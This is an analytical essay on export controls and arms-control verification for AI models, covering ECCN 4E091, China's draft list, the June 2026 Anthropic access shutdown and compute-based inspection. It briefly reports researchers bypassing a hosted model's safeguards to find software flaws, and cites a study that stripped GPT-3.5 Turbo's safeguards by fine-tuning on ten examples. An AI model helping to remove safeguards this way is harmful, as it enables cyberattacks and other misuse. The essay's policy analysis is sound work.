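The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on 13 January 2025, although exporters had until 15 May to comply. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also added a new entry to the American dual-use list, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, for the weights of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations.

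Officials called compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures when they became available. They set the limit at 10²⁶ partly because models trained with less compute were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. The limit was therefore close to the best technology of the time, as the Allies' limits on German aircraft had been.

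Exporting the weights required a licence for every destination. By default, officials would approve licences for 18 partner countries, including Britain, Japan and Germany, and refuse them for everywhere else. Companies based in the partner countries did not need a licence if they stored the weights under specified security measures. The entry also covered foreign models if their developers had trained them on chips subject to American export rules. Customers anywhere could still use a controlled model over the internet.

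Two notes to the entry removed many models from the control. One excluded all published weights. It also excluded models derived from published ones, unless the extra training used more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the compute needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. (The explanatory text in the same document gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, apparently by mistake.) Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute, so almost nobody who adapted an open model would have needed a licence.

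The other note excluded closed models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. Officials would estimate this number by assuming that the developer used the most efficient published methods. If they estimated 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would need no licence, even though it exceeded the main limit, because a buyer could get an open model at least as good for free. The release for equivalent parts in the American design test follows similar reasoning.

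To give companies certainty, the rule allowed the number in this second exclusion to rise but not to fall, even as training became more efficient. The main limit of 10²⁶ operations didn't fall either. The rule therefore adjusted to better open models but not to better training methods, and a company that reached a dangerous ability with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have been free to export the model's weights.

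The rule was stricter about distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data generated by another model, the operations that produced the data counted towards the total. If the other model was also unpublished, the operations used to train it counted too. Suppose a company had trained a small model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, mostly on answers from its own unpublished model, which had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The small model would have counted as using at least 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which was over the limit.

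If model A were much larger, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and no other model came close, military use would not affect whether ECCN 4E091 covered it. If the company published the weights, the entry would cover none of the three examples (A itself, the version fine-tuned on military vehicles, and the copy connected to the targeting database). If the company kept the weights private, the entry would cover the model in all three. The entry was meant to keep the best closed models from people who might misuse them, and it had almost nothing to do with conversion to military use.

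Officials defended the exclusion of open models by saying that they knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also judged that "for now" the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. With open models, small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies could build products such as translation tools. The weakness was that a developer who needed permission to send the weights to one customer in Brazil could publish them for everyone without it. Few companies would give away such an expensive product just to avoid licensing, but the exclusion left that decision to them.

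### Repeal without a test

The control never had a chance to work because in May 2025 the Commerce Department, under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, a law firm's guide for exporters, pointed out that officials had not specifically addressed the control on model weights. A year later GAO recorded the department's explanation that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until officials finished repealing it. The control's entry was in the regulations for some 18 months.

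The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the earlier rule on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule removes ECCN 4E091, so the American control list no longer has an entry for model weights. The law firm attributes the original retreat from the earlier rule to protests from industry and American partners about the rule as a whole, most of which concerned chips. The repeal is therefore poor evidence about whether a control on weights could work.

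American policy now focuses on the chips used to train AI models. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In MTCR terms, the United States has moved from controlling rockets to controlling the factories that make them. Officials can count chips because they are physical objects, but chip controls do not restrict models that have already been trained.

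### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit 14 and restrict the other 26. The prohibited technologies include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. They also include AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) if they serve national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure.

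These two entries depend on what went into a model and whom it serves, not on compute or test results, so they are closer to a design test and would treat the three examples quite differently from ECCN 4E091. If China's own defence ministry built system C as an agent, exporting it would be illegal even though the model inside was unchanged. But the ban seems intended to protect Chinese secrets. A foreign army that downloaded a Chinese open model and connected it to its own targeting database would not be exporting anything from China.

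AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying models that contain restricted technology abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Because those exports would still be licensed, a company might need permission to publish a restricted model for the first time. Under the American rule, publishing a model removed the control on it. China's approach closes that gap, but it lets officials decide what researchers may publish.

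The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any particular country. Since 16 October, a separate rule has required exporters to register certain transfers in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The ministries did not appear to have published a final list by 5 December. Depending on how they define "core technology" and "key sensitive data", the controls could cover many ordinary models or hardly any.

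### Is a capable model a latent weapon?

The argument for the label is that a government would have little time to react, and if it waits for signs of conversion, it will be too late to withhold anything. MTCR members control space launchers as if they were missiles, even though conversion probably takes years. A model may need less than 1% more training, or no change at all, as with system C. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2025 that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything a model can do.

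Opponents can answer that a short conversion distance matters only if the product supplies something scarce, as the SLV-3 motor did for Agni. In system C, the army already has the guns, the sensors and the database, and model A mainly saves its officers time. If the ministry couldn't get A, it would use another model. Opponents can add that a spreadsheet is also very easy to convert but isn't considered a latent weapon.

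That answer is convincing for model A in system C but not for every ability. A model that finds and exploits unknown software flaws gives attackers, who already own computers, the expertise that most of them lack. A model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent would also supply rare knowledge, but the novice would still need the chemicals and a laboratory.

The strongest objection to the label is that nearly all the people the control would burden are harmless. A launcher has a handful of buyers, whereas a general model has an enormous number of users, some of whom are defending against the attacks the control is meant to prevent. The control would also achieve little if a developer in another country published an equally capable model. American officials accepted much of this argument in 2025 when they left open models and weaker closed ones uncontrolled.

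Supporters reply that delay is worth having. The 2025 rule was meant to let governments study each generation of models and develop protections before the weights spread. The old encryption controls probably gave American intelligence several years of such delay. The value of the delay depends on how long it lasts, and if the compute needed to reach a given capability falls even threefold a year, rivals will soon catch up. A few months could still help companies repair flaws that a new model has found, but would do little against a danger that takes years to defend against.

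Supporters have the stronger argument when a model has demonstrated a rare and dangerous ability, but opponents have the stronger argument about capable models in general. A government that accepts both points would apply the label only after a test showed that a model had a specific dangerous ability, and would remove it once freely available models showed the same ability. ECCN 4E091 already had a similar rule for removal, since it excluded closed models that were no better than open ones. But it did not require a test for dangerous abilities, because its main limit was based on the number of operations used to train a model.

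## Applying controls on access, modification and use to AI models

A launch company sells launches to satellite owners without giving them the rocket. An AI developer can similarly sell a model's answers while keeping the weights on its own computers. If the company behind model A had done this instead of publishing the weights, it would have kept most of the control that a launch company has over its rockets.

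### Selling answers instead of weights

| | Satellite launch | Hosted model | Published or stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | A satellite in orbit | Answers | The whole model, permanently |
| What the supplier can see | The satellite and its owner | Requests and answers, if it keeps logs | Nothing |
| How the supplier can stop the user | Refuse the next launch | Close the account | It can't |
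| What can leak to a customer | Know-how, especially after a crash | Answers that can train a rival model | Nothing is left to leak |

A supplier loses as much control over a model when its weights are stolen as when it publishes them, and theft can be quick. At two bytes per weight, A's 400 billion weights fill 800 GB. A thief who reached the file could send it out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in 6,400 seconds, or less than two hours. Hosting therefore limits access only to the extent that the developer keeps its computers secure.

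An AI developer has a harder job controlling use than a launch company, which has few customers and plenty of time to examine each satellite. A popular model may answer millions of requests a day, so software has to do most of the screening. A request to find a flaw in a program can look the same whether it comes from the program's maker or from a criminal. Customers can also save the model's answers and train another model on them, a process called distillation.

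Anthropic, an American developer, controls access by offering one model in two tiers. Its November 2026 announcement describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. Fable is available to the public and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. As in the American export exception for hacking tools, the access a customer gets depends on who it is.

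### The shutdown of June 2026

The US government treated access to earlier versions of the same two models as an export. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to Mythos or Fable. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that another American company had raised the alarm. Researchers had reportedly bypassed the safeguards in a way that let users discover unknown software flaws and produce working attacks. If so, the conversion apparently required no retraining, since the weights were still on Anthropic's computers.

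Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. A launch company knows who owns each satellite, but a company that sells access to a model online may know little more about a customer than an email address and a payment card. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the sudden loss of access also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

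On 26 June a second letter removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for named organisations and their foreign employees. According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Four days later the government lifted the restrictions on both models. The government had also asked OpenAI, a rival developer, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

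If Anthropic had published the weights, the first letter would have achieved nothing. A government that wants this option has to make sure before a model's release that the developer keeps the weights private. It should also require the developer to identify customers of the more dangerous tier in advance, so that the government can cut off some of them without cutting off a hospital or an ally.

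### Is an answer an export?

The letter depended on a doubtful legal theory. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog discusses whether a provider exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt to a model and receives a reply. Officials had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export, as long as they can't download it and don't receive any code or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

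Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have it. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreign person. One customer with employees in Canada sued.

The older view makes sense for ordinary software, because a person who uses an accounting program online learns nothing about how to build one. It makes less sense for a capable model. Under most export rules, "technology" includes advice, so an engineer who emails a foreign missile designer instructions for building a guidance set may need a licence. The same instructions are just as useful if a model wrote them. A rule could therefore cover only answers that contain controlled information or working attack tools. This is close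 to what Mayer Brown calls the narrower reading of the letter, under which officials worried about what the models could produce rather than about AI models in general. In practice, only the developer could apply such a rule, by screening its model's answers.

### Fine-tuning as a conversion step

The MTCR leaves manned aircraft uncontrolled but restricts the software that turns them into large drones. A similar rule for model B would leave model A uncontrolled and restrict some part of the fine-tuning. The rule could apply to the labelled photographs, the training service or the adapted weights.

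The photographs are a poor choice for control because pictures of tanks and missile launchers appear in newspapers, museum catalogues and videos of parades, and export rules normally exempt published material. Controlling data makes more sense when civilians don't have it, as with radar recordings of enemy vehicles, but armed forces already keep those secret. The data for removing a model's safeguards is even harder to control, because so little is needed. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20.

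They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, which shows both the appeal and the limits of controlling the service. The company that runs it receives the training data and keeps the resulting model, so it can check both and refuse the job. But anyone who has downloaded A can do the training on other computers. With the figures used earlier, B's fine-tuning takes 3.6 × 10²² operations. If one of Nvidia's H100 chips does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the job takes

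3.6 × 10²² ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 9 × 10⁷ seconds,

or 25,000 hours on one chip. A cluster of 128 chips would finish in about eight days. The American rule of November 2026 on data centres applies only above the equivalent of roughly 760 such chips, so it would miss the job entirely. It is much better at catching the original training of A, which would take 760 chips nearly four years.

The adapted weights are the closest counterpart to the aircraft software, especially if the engineers use a common shortcut. They leave A's weights unchanged and train a small add-on, known as an adapter, that adjusts how A works. Suppose one of A's tables of weights has 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, or about 268 million numbers. The engineers can approximate the change to that table by multiplying two narrow tables, one with 16 columns and the other with 16 rows. These contain

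2 × 16,384 × 16 = 524,288 numbers,

which is 1/512 as many. At the same ratio for the whole model, the adapter would take up about 1.6 GB instead of 800 GB. It does nothing without A, and it may have only a military use. A control list could name adapters trained for particular military tasks while schools and hospitals went on using A.

But an adapter is much easier to make than software that flies a transport plane. Many teams could train one to recognise tanks, so refusing to export one might delay the buyer by only a few weeks. The rule would be worth having mainly for adapters trained on scarce data, such as those radar recordings. It would have little effect on adapters that only remove safeguards, because they are cheap to make.

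Controls on modification would not cover System C because nobody modifies a model to build it. If A were a hosted model, its developer might notice requests that combine enemy positions with the range of an artillery battery. But a defence ministry is unlikely to send such secrets to a company's computers. It would probably ask for a copy of A to run in its own data centre, and a developer that agreed would lose the logs and the ability to cut off access. The developer would then have to rely on a promise in the contract, much as China relied on North Korea's promise about the trucks.

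### The American guidance of May 2025

Catch-all controls apply to AI through the computers that train the models. In its policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) warned that advanced chips used to train AI models could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to military intelligence in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and in Macau. American rules define a military-intelligence user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces. The statement explained when existing catch-all controls might require a licence, but added no new entry to the control list.

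The controls apply when a company or person knows that the model will serve one of those uses. An exporter may then need a licence to ship chips to a cloud company, in any country, that will use them to train the model for a customer based in China. A cloud company that already has the chips may need a licence before using them for that training. The guidance also covers Americans who provide support or services for the training, even if they ship nothing. The Commerce Department may add a foreign company that helps train such a model to its main blacklist, even if the company breaks no rule.

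The statement defines training as feeding "large quantities of data" into a model while improving its performance with optimisation algorithms. The original training of A plainly fits this definition. Fine-tuning B uses the same method, but a lawyer could argue that a few thousand photographs are not a large quantity. If a Chinese reconnaissance unit ordered B, the purpose of the rule would favour including it, and officials could easily remove the doubt by adding the word "fine-tuning". System C involves no training, so the guidance doesn't cover it, even if the same unit uses it.

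The Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't appear to have withdrawn the guidance. Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security Policy Statement clarifying export controls*, an entry in an online policy tracker, lists it as adopted, though the entry may not reflect changes since the November 2026 rule. In any case, the guidance only interpreted catch-all controls that already existed. The Commerce Department used one of those controls, on military intelligence, as a basis for its letter to Anthropic a year later.

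### What a cloud provider must know

The November 2026 rule added a simpler test, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company is based and how much computing power the customer gets. The purpose of the work generally doesn't matter. The rule covers both training and running models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security exempts only commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. Officials review licence applications case by case.

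| | Guidance of May 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider must know about the customer | Whether it is based in an embargoed country or Macau | The same, including its ultimate parent company |
| What it must know about the work | Whether the model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction | Whether the work is a commercial recommender system |
| What it must know about the amount | Nothing | Whether it exceeds the equivalent of about 760 H100 chips |

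A provider can't avoid the May 2025 test by not asking questions, because knowledge again includes being aware that something is highly probable. Miller Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* suggests that the guidance itself put cloud companies on notice, so officials might assume that a provider with Chinese customers knew about a violation.

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued separately on the same day, covers diverted chips. Its new warning signs include a cloud company that can't confirm that its users are based outside China, according to Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025). Under the guidance, sellers should also look more closely at data centres with at least 10 megawatts of power for advanced chips. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and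 cooling, 10 megawatts can power around 7,000 chips, more than nine times the threshold in the 2026 rule.

The newer test is easier to apply because a provider can look up a company's owners and count the chips the company rents. The provider usually can't tell what a customer's model is for, and many customers pay for privacy and encrypt their data. But the newer rule doesn't cover anything below its threshold. If the ministry stores A at one byte per weight, A fits in the memory of a single server with eight H100 chips, so the ministry could run system C on about 1% of the permitted computing power. For a job that small, only the catch-all controls apply, and they depend on the provider finding out what the customer is doing.

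The new threshold also raises problems. Morrison Foerster notes that it combines data centres networked to work as one, so a provider has to know how its sites share work. A data centre that buys chips and later starts serving a Chinese company needs a licence for the change. Centres that were already providing that much power to such companies have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

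### A general purpose criterion for models

A rule based on the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion might prohibit holding any AI model except for permitted purposes, and require the type and quantity of models held to fit those purposes. It would cover A, B and C without naming them.

"Type" roughly corresponds to what a model has been trained to do. A road agency, for example, has no obvious reason to own an adapter that recognises missile launchers. "Quantity" is much harder to apply to models. Fifty tonnes of chlorine can poison more people than fifty kilograms, but fifty copies of A contain no more knowledge than one, and a holder can make another copy at any time.

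The amount of use is a better measure. Suppose a security firm is hired to test the networks of 50 clients, each with 200 machines, and sends the model about 20 requests per machine each month. It would need

50 × 200 × 20 = 200,000 requests a month.

If the logs show five million requests, the firm has to explain why it needs 25 times as many. But those logs exist only if the model is hosted or the firm keeps honest records. A criminal may also need only a few requests to break into one hospital's computer systems. In that case, as with the single chlorine cylinder, the purpose alone would have to make the use illegal, and investigators could try to prove that purpose from messages or training data.

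The larger obstacle is agreeing on what to prohibit. States have banned chemical weapons, so a factory that makes one can't justify it as national defence, but no treaty bans using a computer to help choose military targets, so a purpose test would leave system C legal. Agreement is easier for dangerous uses that are already illegal. The Convention forbids its members to assist anyone "in any way" in making chemical weapons, and the national laws that implement it could probably be applied to a person who trains a model for that purpose. A general purpose criterion for AI would therefore work best as a criminal offence for a few agreed purposes. It would be a poor basis for licensing, because the holder of a general model may have thousands of purposes, too many for officials to review.

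### What an inspector could see

Models A and B are very hard to tell apart by looking at their files, each of which is about 800 GB of numbers. An inspector allowed to run them could show both photographs of tanks and find that B identifies the tanks more accurately. But the inspector would have to know which ability to test for, just as the chemical inspectors' instrument can identify only the chemicals in its library. Examining the model inside C would reveal nothing, since it is the same as A. The evidence would be in the targeting database and its connections, on a secret military network that few governments would open to inspectors.

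Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its buildings, power supply and cooling, but not whether its chips are training a translator or a weapon. AI is also used throughout the economy, and in Vaynman and Volpe's theory, agreement is least likely when a technology is this widespread and its military and civilian uses are this hard to tell apart. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore try to check how much computing power goes into training, rather than whether a model is peaceful or military.

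*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes detailed measures that would let governments stop all training above a set amount of compute. Its authors include a member of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. The measures include a worldwide registry of advanced chips, identity checks on people who buy or rent them, and audits of computing records. The paper also proposes building limits into the hardware. For example, a chip might stop working unless its owner renews a licence, or connect only to a fixed set of other chips.

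| Measure from arms control | Possible counterpart for AI | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of sites and stocks | Registry of chips and their owners | Size and location of military computing |
| Advance notice of launches | Notice before a large training run | A developer's plans and timetable |
| Visible differences between bombers | Chips that connect only in small groups | Few, but the owner loses flexibility |
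| Comparing a plant's records with its stocks | Comparing declared work with computing logs | Customers and training methods |
| "Blinded" chemical analysis | Hardware that reports only a breach | Few, if the owner can trust the device |
| Challenge inspection | Short-notice visit to a data centre | Anything else running there |

The limit on connections is the most promising of these. Large training runs need thousands of chips that exchange data quickly, whereas answering questions needs far fewer chips working together. A data centre whose chips connect only in small groups could serve customers but would struggle to train a large new model. Like removing a bomber's bomb bay, limiting connections changes what the equipment can do, and an inspector could check it without reading any customer's data. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that some of their mechanisms, particularly the changes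 to hardware, aren't ready to use.

Comparing records with capacity works only for large computing jobs. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100 chips, which can do about 10²⁵ useful operations in 30 days, and its customers' declared work adds up to 6 × 10²⁴. Inspectors would then have to account for the other 4 × 10²⁴ operations, just as they would for two missing tonnes of a chemical. But fine-tuning B would take only about 0.35% of the centre's monthly capacity, which ordinary idle time and rounding errors could easily hide.

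Inspections would also have to be fast. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two limits found in regulatory proposals, a total of 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster of chips. A cluster of that size working at 40% of its peak speed would reach the total in

10²⁵ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 250,000 seconds,

which is just under three days. With the five days' notice that many chemical plants get, a developer could start and finish a prohibited run before inspectors arrived. A visit could still find the evidence afterwards, but by then someone could have copied the weights elsewhere.

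Inspecting an AI model carries one secrecy risk that inspecting a missile doesn't, because an inspector who copies the model's weights has the whole product. Inspectors should therefore test a model on its owner's machines and leave without any storage devices. Even then, thorough testing could reveal abilities that the owner wanted to keep secret.

### Lessons from earlier agreements

Wasil and colleagues studied nuclear safeguards, the START treaties, the chemical and biological weapons conventions and the Wassenaar Arrangement for lessons on AI. Their main conclusion is that an agreement needs strong verification. They contrast the inspections of nuclear and chemical sites with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal way to check compliance. The Soviet Union belonged to that convention but ran a secret biological weapons programme from 1973 to 1991, which employed more than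 50,000 people. Other governments learned its scale from two defectors, in 1989 and 1992.

Inspectors seem to be best at checking declared sites and following up tips. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, but it was an Iranian opposition group that exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The agency's inspectors then went in and confirmed violations. An agreement on AI would probably need safe ways for a developer's employees to report a hidden training run, especially since so little would be visible from outside.

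Negotiators also have to decide how much intrusion to accept. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Wasil and colleagues, it worried that the plan would expose companies' confidential information, and argued that cheats could still hide work in places they didn't have to declare. Checks on AI could face both objections, since logs reveal trade secrets and B needs only a small cluster. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to tolerate more intrusion as they come to see AI as more dangerous. But treaties can also become less intrusive over time. START I put inspectors at certain missile plants around the clock, where they could examine every vehicle big enough to carry a missile. New START dropped this, and Wasil and colleagues suggest cost and greater trust as reasons.

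Al Ramiah and colleagues build on earlier proposals for international agreements, including Wasil's, but trust tests of dangerous abilities less. Wasil and colleagues want an international body's technical staff to interpret such tests, whereas Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that tests miss dangers nobody has thought of. They would use a compute limit to trigger a halt, and broad tests only to decide when to lower that limit. The warning in *The Closing Window* about training on small computers is a more serious problem for both proposals. It doesn't refute the lesson about verification, but it means that a system built around large data centres may work only for a limited time.

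Wasil and colleagues also found that agreements attract members by offering them benefits. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear power, and the OPCW supports peaceful chemistry. For AI, the obvious offer is cheap hosted access to advanced models, much as Chow wanted suppliers to offer launches to countries that gave up their own rockets. A country would have to trust the supplier not to switch the model off, and the shutdown of June 2026 will have made that harder.

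Enforcement may be the hardest part of arms control to copy for AI. The IAEA and the OPCW can't impose sanctions and have to take serious violations to the UN Security Council, where Russia used its veto to protect Syria. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, also have vetoes. An AI agency that relied on the Council could report that either of them had broken an agreement, but the accused country could block any penalty.
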